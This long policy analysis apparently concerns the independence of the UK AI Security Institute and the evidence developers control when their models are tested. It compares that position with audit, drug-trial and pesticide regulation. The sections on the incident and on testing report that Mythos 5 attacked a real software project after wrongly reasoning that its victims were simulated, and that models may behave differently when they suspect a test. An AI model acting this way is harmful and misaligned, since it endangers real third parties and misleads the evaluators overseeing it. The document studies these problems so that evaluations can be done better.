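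That average hid a small split. Readers who worried about climate change gave the advocate more credit than the neutral professor, while those who worried less gave him less. The split appeared even over garden tiles, which few people feel strongly about. An office that serves politicians of every party, as the Congressional Budget Office does, should worry about such a split even when its average rating goes up.

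Van Sebille and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey by Viktoria Cologna and others, in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. In the same study, advocacy made a scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. A professor can probably accept seeming less objective, but an evaluation office may not be able to, because objectivity is most of what it offers.

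### What people expect, and how the advice is given

People seem to trust an expert less when the expert does something they did not expect. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Anna Rabinovich and others, who led some participants to believe that climate scientists aim to inform the public and others to believe that they aim to persuade it. Each group put more trust in a message that matched the aim it had been led to expect. Similarly, Zhang found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that the journal had made one.

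An office that promises to make no recommendations therefore risks losing more trust if it later makes one. If AISI called for a ban, it would probably lose more trust than a campaign group that made the same demand, because it has told readers to expect only findings. This is a reason for AISI to keep its rule, but a weaker reason for a new office to adopt it, since nobody would be surprised by recommendations from an office that had made them from the start.

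The way an expert gives advice also matters. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) reports three experiments in Germany, with about 2,000 people each, on pandemic school closures, domestic flights and the shooting of wolves. In each, an invented professor reported a finding and drew a policy conclusion from it. In the "epistocrat" version, he claimed that the science settled the matter and that politicians must now listen. In the "honest broker" version, he reported the same finding and leaned toward the same conclusion, but mentioned opposing considerations and called for an open debate about how to weigh them.

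On flights and wolves, the honest broker gained about 0.4 points of trust on a seven-point scale. Most of this gain came from people who disliked his policy. Among firm opponents, trust in him was 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than trust in the epistocrat. The effect was much weaker for schools, and people who already wanted them open trusted him slightly less when he invited a debate.

Both professors gave advice, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have trusted a professor who gave none even more. They do show that an expert can take a side and keep much of his opponents' trust if he admits what his evidence leaves out. In five studies with 2,034 people in total, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues also found that people trusted a scientist more when the researchers described the scientist as intellectually humble. AISI's directors may have gained some trust by telling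 the Prime Minister that they were "highly uncertain", but they could have said the same while making a recommendation.

Readers' existing opinions mattered more than any of this. In the German study, participants rated their support for pandemic contact bans from 1 to 7. The strongest supporters trusted a professor who wanted schools closed about 3 points more than the strongest opponents did. His style changed participants' trust by only 0.15 points. Their politics also affected how much they believed his evidence, which was the same in both styles.

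### From one scientist to a public office

None of these experiments involved an AI evaluation office, and nobody appears to have run one that did. Most of them used an individual scientist whom participants didn't know and wouldn't hear from again. The exception was Zhang's experiment on *Nature*, and Zhang left open whether its result applies beyond scientific journals.

Some of the gains from advocacy probably don't transfer to a government evaluator. The Dutch professor seemed more sensitive after describing his own garden, which a government directorate cannot easily imitate. The losses might still transfer, because readers can forget one professor's opinion about nuclear power, but AISI will publish another report next month, and people who hated its last recommendation may remember who made it. The experiments measured trust within minutes of reading a single text, so they could not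 detect lasting resentment.

Surveys can show who trusts public expert bodies but not why. In *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024) used five surveys of 5,448 people in all to track trust in the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare during the pandemic. Trust in the health ministry fell early on, but trust in the country's main scientific institutions stayed high for two years, even though the institute was central to managing the crisis. People over 50 and people who did not support the right-wing Finns Party were more likely to trust both the institute and the ministry, so the institute's expert status evidently did not stop trust in it from varying with people's politics.

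AISI also cannot control which policies people associate with its findings. Post and Bienzeisler cite research by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, who found that Republicans were more sceptical of climate change when they associated it with government regulation than with free-market policies. Andy Burnham announced his international compact within a day of receiving AISI's letter. Many people will have heard the warning and the policy together, so those who disliked the compact had a motive to doubt the warning, even though AISI had made no recommendations.

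Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people different versions of AISI's report on Mythos Preview, with findings alone, with policy options, or with a call to restrict the model. They could tell half of the readers beforehand that AISI makes no recommendations, to see whether that promise alone increases trust. They should also recruit legislators and staff at AI companies, whose opinions may differ from the general public's. A developer might refuse access to an office that had called for a ban on its last model, even if voters admired the office for doing so. In that case, staying out of policy advice would be worthwhile because it protects access, regardless of its effect on public trust.

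### Trust and the quality of the data

Even if the rule increased trust, the office would not necessarily deserve it. None of these experiments compared good evidence with bad. Beall's participants rated Wilson's competence after reading a few sentences, with no way to check his research. Zhang's Trump supporters turned down articles about vaccines because of an editorial about an election, and the editorial gave them little information about the articles' accuracy.

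An office with a favourite policy has a motive to shade its findings, so readers can reasonably trust an office a little more if they learn it has none. But the rule against policy advice does not fill gaps in the evidence the developer supplied. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that AISI reports honestly and, independently, a 70% chance that the developer gave it what it needed. The chance that both are true is 56%. If the rule raises her estimate of AISI's honesty to 95%, the combined chance rises to about 67%. Even if she were certain that AISI was honest, the combined chance could not exceed 70% until she learned more about what the developer had supplied.

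## What developers supply to evaluators and how it can mislead

When AISI tests an unreleased commercial model, the model normally stays on the developer's computers, and AISI's staff send it tasks over a connection the developer provides. The developer therefore decides which version of the model answers, how much of its workings the testers can see, and when the testing ends. The developer also holds records that could confirm or contradict AISI's results, such as the results of its own tests and its logs of what customers do. AISI can check some of this material but has to take the rest on trust.

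### The model version, depth of access and testing time

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so evaluators may be testing an earlier version. Developers can also change what surrounds the model, such as its standing instructions or the filters that block dangerous answers. An office can check for these changes after release by giving the public model the same tasks and comparing the scores. It could infer from a large gap that something had changed, but not what. Before release, the office can only rely on the developer's assurance that customers will get the model it is testing.

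The most basic form of access lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers. They can verify those answers completely because they have the whole exchange. But if the model refuses to help with an attack, they can't tell whether it is unable to help or merely trained to refuse, so they also need a version without safeguards. Results from that version may not apply to the one customers use. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI cyber test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards on its general-release models had been off. An office has to test both versions to learn what a model can do and what an ordinary customer could get out of it.

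Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Evaluators can use these reasoning traces to see, for example, that a model failed because a tool broke, or that it had guessed it was being tested. Developers often show customers only a summary, so evaluators need permission to read the full trace, and they cannot easily tell whether anything has been removed from it.

The deepest access is to the model's internals, meaning the numbers that make it up and the activity inside it as it runs. Researchers can search these for signs of abilities or intentions that never appear in its answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites work by Stephen Casper and others which found that prompts and answers alone are not enough for many rigorous audits. An evaluator with its own copy of the model could also confirm for itself which version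 it had tested. Developers have a good reason to refuse to provide a copy, since anyone who stole it would have the product, and the risk grows with every national institute that receives one. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* also identifies this trade-off between access and security.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has had more than basic access. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details". The post does not mention internals. Knowing how a filter works helps testers find holes in it faster, which helps the developer fix them. But it also means that the time AISI needs to break a safeguard may be a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

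An office can report how long it had with a model without relying on anyone else, but it is less able to know what a longer test would have found. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days. A person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a team has a 5% chance of discovering a particular dangerous ability on any working day, it has a 19% chance of finding it within four days and a 64% chance within twenty. Finding nothing in four days would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks that ability.

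### Records that only the developer holds

Developers test their models throughout development and publish some of the results at release. A government evaluator can repeat a published test if the developer shares the tasks and settings, but it may not know which other tests were run.

Usage data are harder still to check. They show who uses a model, what for, and how often the filters catch something dangerous. An office could use them to judge whether its tests resemble real use. But when a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer holds the logs, and the office can't reconstruct them by testing the model. Even a developer willing to share them may have promised its customers not to.

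Whether evaluators can investigate an incident themselves depends on where it happens. AISI could investigate the July attack because it began in AISI's own test. Anthropic separately restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript to see what it would do. Kumari reports that the model launched the attack in 83% of these reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI and Anthropic each had enough material to notice if the other's account was badly wrong.

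Outside evaluators rely on others to tell them about incidents that happen elsewhere. In September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Evaluators who assessed OpenAI's models that summer could not have considered the breach unless someone who knew about it had told them.

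### What is public about the access agreements

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and published them on its website. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described them to Parliament in March 2026, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also said that Anthropic was building an assistant for the government's website and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. The companies that AISI assesses are therefore also partners of the government it belongs to. A minister who fell out with Anthropic over a test result would risk the government's other work with the company as well as the next test, though this is not evidence that anyone has pressured AISI.

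By October 2025 AISI had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after, according to the minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government will not routinely disclose which models AISI can get. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

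When AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer refused access, AISI chose to test something else, or AISI tested the model and withheld the result. AISI's published reports are therefore also a selection, made by rules that readers can't see.

The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US institute access to major models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

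It is unclear from these British and American accounts whether developers may read draft reports, and whether they may delay or prevent publication or only correct errors and remove secrets. It is also unclear how much time testers are due and what happens to the results if a developer withdraws halfway through. These terms matter a great deal to readers. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which alerts readers that material may have been removed. AISI and the American centre could include a similar disclosure in every report without revealing anything about the model.

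### The lowest of ten runs

A developer can mislead a government evaluator without telling it anything false. Suppose a developer tests how often its model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as taking over a simulated network. It runs the whole test ten times, and the success rate varies by chance from run to run, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer then sends the evaluator only the lowest result.

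If the results are normally distributed, the lowest of ten independent runs falls on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The office should therefore expect a reported figure of about 22%, because 30 − (1.54 × 5) = 22.3. The reported figure would be a genuine test result, and the developer could produce the log to prove it.

The difference matters if anyone acts on the number. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 25%. A single run of this model has a 16% chance of scoring below that line. With ten runs, there is an 82% chance that at least one will.

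An office that knew there had been ten runs, and roughly how much the results varied, could add back the expected 7.7 points and get an estimate of 30%. That estimate would typically be off by about 3 points, compared with 1.6 if the office had received all ten results and averaged them. If the office doesn't know how many runs there were, it can't choose the right correction. The table shows how much the correction depends on the number of runs.

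| Runs the developer made | Expected lowest result when the mean is 30% | Mean that a reported 22% would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 22% | 30% |
| 30 | 20% | 32% |

The office may not catch this by running the test once itself. If it got 30%, eight points above the developer's figure, it would have no grounds for an accusation, because two honest single runs would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. If the same developer's figures came out well below the office's own for one model after another, chance would become an unlikely explanation, but those models would already be on sale. It is better to ask at the start how many runs the developer did and to request all of them. Unless the office has a legal right to the logs, though, it has to trust the developer's answer to that too.

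The correction also assumes that the runs differed only by luck. If the developer changed the prompts or the computing budget between runs, the lowest result may come from the least serious attempt. In that case, the highest result is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, and for ten runs like these it would be about 38% on average. The office's estimate would then still be too low after adding 7.7 points to the lowest result.

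### FrontierMath and Llama 4 Maverick

Two disputes outside government show these problems in practice. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, published in November 2024 to test AI models. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch had held back a set for checking. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

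Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted this was a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but the promise was verbal. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had done its own test.

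When Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored only about 10%, well below the score OpenAI had reported in December. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, and the gap has several possible innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time in December, Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems, and the released o3 was not the same model as the one OpenAI had demonstrated. The last difference matters most for an evaluation office, because both scores could be accurate and a customer who relied on the December score would still be wrong about the product.

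Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a clearer case of a developer submitting a different version from the one it released. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta launched Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating that placed it second on the site's leaderboard. Meta's announcement mentioned that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Users who downloaded Maverick noticed that it wrote differently from the model on the site, which was chattier and used many emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to please voters. When the site added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

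Later that month, Shivalika Singh and others claimed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study. If the count is right, this is the lowest-of-ten problem in reverse, because a company that wants to look capable reports its highest score. Outsiders could expose the switch because Meta let anyone use the model, which Anthropic did not do with Mythos Preview.

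Both cases concerned prestige, so the companies wanted high scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score because it means fewer precautions and an easier release. But it may also want a high one, as the sceptics suspected Anthropic did in April 2026. An office therefore can't correct a developer's figures by assuming they always err in the same direction.

### Models that behave differently when tested

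Evidence can also mislead when everyone involved is honest. A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly convenient password or a company with no customers, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. People have mostly worried that models will behave better in tests, but AISI's July incident shows that a model may also behave worse because it treats its victims as part of the exercise.

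Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the conditions of that incident and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models.

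This is a problem for anyone who relies on reasoning traces, because a developer could point to the trace and say that the model misbehaved only because it thought nobody in the scenario was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count the bad behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, given that the model's stated belief was inconsistent with its answers. It is harder to detect from traces when a model behaves well because it suspects a test, since there is no incident to investigate. The best check would be to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour with ordinary customers, which the developer holds.

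### An evaluator's fear of losing access

Wanting to stay on good terms with developers can affect an office's reports even if nobody threatens it. Staff may choose a milder adjective, leave out a doubtful result, or spend their limited time on a less embarrassing test. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's finding that researchers who depend on the industry's resources face this kind of pressure even without explicit censorship.

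AISI's record gives some reassurance. It reported the July incident in August and published a detailed investigation in October, and neither was flattering to Anthropic. But outsiders cannot tell how many other unwelcome findings, if any, AISI softened.

On 1 September, within weeks of AISI's first report on the incident, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Anthropic was retaliating, and pressure from Washington is a much more likely explanation. Still, AISI's staff would have noticed the timing, and a less confident office might have concluded that publishing such reports puts its access at risk.

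### How AISI lost early access in autumn 2026

The US government had already shown that it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. The order also covered cyber defenders from allied countries. Four days after it was issued, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only "a handful of organisations" to have had access to both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order after less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

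Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the United States to share relevant information before imposing similar restrictions again (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

Anthropic then made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, and wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners "as quickly as possible". Some officials in London suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times' report. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have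 the model either.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him crediting AISI's "trusted relationships" for being able to test models that represent big jumps in capability.

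On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that Washington made the request because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies did not comment publicly, and the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with them and with Washington, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

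The White House's argument was sensible but incomplete. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous whoever has it, and a government might reasonably want to fix its own systems before others receive the model. But AISI's early testing serves the same purpose for Britain, and a review with no published time limit could last until after the model's release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. The next day he announced that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. In his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he mentioned talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

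Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the coverage does not date the request or its withdrawal. For Mythos 5.1, the gap in access began earlier, when the model launched on 1 September, and it isn't clear that it has ended. In his announcement, Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that he did not specify every model AISI was testing, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI may well have received Mythos 5.1 since then, but the announcement is not evidence that it did.

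Narayan was careful about how long the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", he told Bloomberg, though he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was much more pessimistic. After the Mythos 5.1 news, he called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal somewhat weakens his argument, since it suggests that an ally can negotiate to regain access. But a minister had to lobby for that access, which AISI used to get from the companies without a minister's help.

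The episode also shows a limit of the obvious remedy, a British law requiring developers to hand over their models. Such a law would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the US government had forbidden it to comply, as the June order would have done. Anthropic would then have to break one country's law or the other's, and its headquarters, staff and computers are mostly in America.

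Losing access altogether is easier to notice than receiving a weaker version of a model or a selected result. AISI knew it did not have Mythos 5.1, and journalists found out within about a week.

### Two ways to judge an evaluator's access

AEF-1, a standard from a group of independent testers called the AI Evaluator Forum, tries to set minimum conditions for a credible outside evaluation. Conrad Stosz and others published it in 2025. Under the standard, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model anything, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and to revise their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must be able to decide for themselves what to test, how to test it and how to present the results, and they should be open about their methods.

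An office could use AEF-1 to report on its own working conditions, so that readers would know if it had only four days for an evaluation or no say over the final text. But the standard applies to one evaluation at a time, so an office could meet every condition and still have no model to test the following month.

Adan and colleagues devised the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) for this longer-term problem. Power covers who designs the tests and who controls the resources they need, including computers, data, money and models. Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as time limits and publication rules. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the model. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish its findings, attack a model without risking its own access,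 and continue evaluating the next release.

They count a resource as the evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will. AISI does well on some of this, since it writes many of its own tests, owns its software and has a large public budget. But by that rule an unreleased model is never AISI's own resource, because AISI cannot test one without the developer's approval. In autumn 2026, it could not count on being able to test the next release. Its freedom to publish depends on terms that are not public.

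The framework paper also examines who did what in the three joint tests published by the international network of AI safety institutes, which has ten members. In each test, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

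The study relied on published documents, so it could have missed work that nobody wrote down. It does not claim that Kenya would have been unable to repeat the tests. It found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects, where teams that designed their own tests but did not control the resources achieved partial independence at most.

Dividing the work is efficient, and Kenya's researchers could write tests in Kiswahili that British researchers could not. But a reader who sees that ten institutes contributed to a result might think all ten checked it. If the leaders received an unusual version of a model or set it up wrongly, the members who only wrote tasks or annotated data would have had little chance of noticing.

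## What other fields show when the assessed party supplies the evidence

Nobody appears to have measured how far AI evaluations go wrong when the developer controls the evidence. But regulators in older industries have relied for decades on evidence from the companies they judge, and in a few cases researchers or official investigators have worked out how this affected the findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories paid outside auditors to measure their pollution. Drug and pesticide companies pay for studies of their own products. In the United States, Boeing's employees did part of the aviation regulator's job.

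### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered certain heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. Auditors visited each factory three times, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the rules required auditors to hold relevant degrees, renew their certificates every two years and stop auditing a factory after three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

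The safeguards didn't work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples.

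The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 240 to stay under the old rules. They assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

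Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the factories that were under the old rules. The auditors of those factories did not know that this might happen. The table shows the results for all pollutants combined.

| | Old rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers repeated them | 55.7% | 61.5% |
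| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false compliance by about 81%. Under the old rules, auditors tended to report figures just inside the limit, presumably because these attracted less attention than very good ones. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

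Some audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more pollution at factories under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. The researchers could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because they introduced all three together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

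About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the control factories. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's focus on extreme violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

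The same team also tested more frequent government inspections and reported preliminary results to the experiment's funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Doubling inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty. Better audits seem to have worked because the factories expected the regulator to act on them. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

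AISI already has one part of this reform, because the public pays its staff. But Gujarat's factories also lost the power to choose their auditor, whereas a developer can still decline to work with AISI. That difference matters because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules, with the same staff and equipment, reported less pollution where the factory could decide whether to hire them again.

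### Drug trials that companies pay for

Companies fund many of the clinical trials of their own drugs, and doctors read the results in journals. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared these trials with trials that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

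Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

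Some individual comparisons show larger gaps. *Randomised trials in context* cites a study by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered trials, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had favourable outcomes, compared with 50% of government-sponsored ones. Part of this gap may not be due to bias, since companies have good reason to spend money on drugs they expect to succeed.

Sponsored trials did not look worse on most standard checks for poor methods, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

 

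The reviewers concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the causes they suspect, including the choice of question, the study design, the analysis, selective reporting and a flattering write-up.

A company can get a favourable result by testing its product against a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even when companies tested their drugs against rivals' drugs, the sponsor's product tended to get the better result. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* identifies sponsorship as the main factor associated with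 the results of trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs.

Suppose a new painkiller helps 50% of patients, while an old one helps 55% at its full dose and 40% at half dose. A company that tests its new painkiller against the half dose will typically win by 10 points with honest data. In a trial with 500 patients on each drug, it would have to falsify about 75 records to win by the same margin against the full dose. An inspector might catch the falsified records, but could check every record in the half-dose trial without finding anything wrong. A developer could get a misleadingly low score on a hacking test in the same way, by giving its model too little computing time.

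Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored papers than in unsponsored ones. A minister reading a developer's report on a new model should therefore rely more on the scores than on the summary.

Drug regulators know much more than journal readers do. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis. The FDA also learns about most trials before they start, because a company generally needs its clearance to give people an unapproved drug. The European Medicines Agency has relied more on companies' own analyses, and did not begin a pilot with data on individual patients until 2022.

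Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much this extra knowledge matters in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals published about them. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

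When AISI reads a developer's own test results, its position is closer to the doctor's than to the FDA's, because nobody is required to tell it which other tests the developer ran. Even with access to patient data, the FDA could not learn how well the old painkiller works at full dose if nobody had tested that. The FDA can reduce this problem by discussing a trial's design with the company before the trial starts. AISI can avoid it in tests it designs itself, if the developer gives it enough time and access.

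### Glyphosate and the European Food Safety Authority

A company that wants European approval for a pesticide must pay for the safety studies and submit them. One member state writes the first assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it. There is a good reason to make the company pay, since taxpayers would otherwise fund tests of a product that someone else will profit from. But this also means that the company commissions the studies officials use to judge its product.

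Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

IARC toxicologist Kate Guyton said the main difference between the IARC and EFSA assessments was that IARC chose to use only publicly available studies, according to the campaign site GMWatch. EFSA also used studies that manufacturers had submitted. The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen* objected that only regulators could read most of these, so outside scientists could not check EFSA's reasoning.

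EFSA argued in its defence that a study's sponsor doesn't matter if the scientists design, conduct and report it well. Alberta Farmer Express' *Scientists take sides* reports that its spokesman added that EFSA had considered hundreds of studies, some of them independent, and had published detailed information about each one. The Cochrane results suggest that the claim about sponsorship was too confident, because sponsorship was associated with better results even among drug trials that passed the standard checks. But EFSA's case is stronger than a drug company's would be, because pesticide laboratories follow prescribed methods for most safety studies, which leaves the manufacturer less freedom to choose a design that favours its product.

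Critics also accused officials of relying on the manufacturers' analysis. Germany's risk-assessment agency, which did much of the original work on glyphosate's health effects, at first reported a significant increase in only one type of tumour in one animal study. GMWatch's *Expert reports suggest agencies did not examine the original studies* describes the work of the toxicologist Peter Clausing, who says the agency had used the companies' statistical tests. After IARC's verdict, the agency rechecked the data and acknowledged significant increases in seven of twelve studies, but still concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer.

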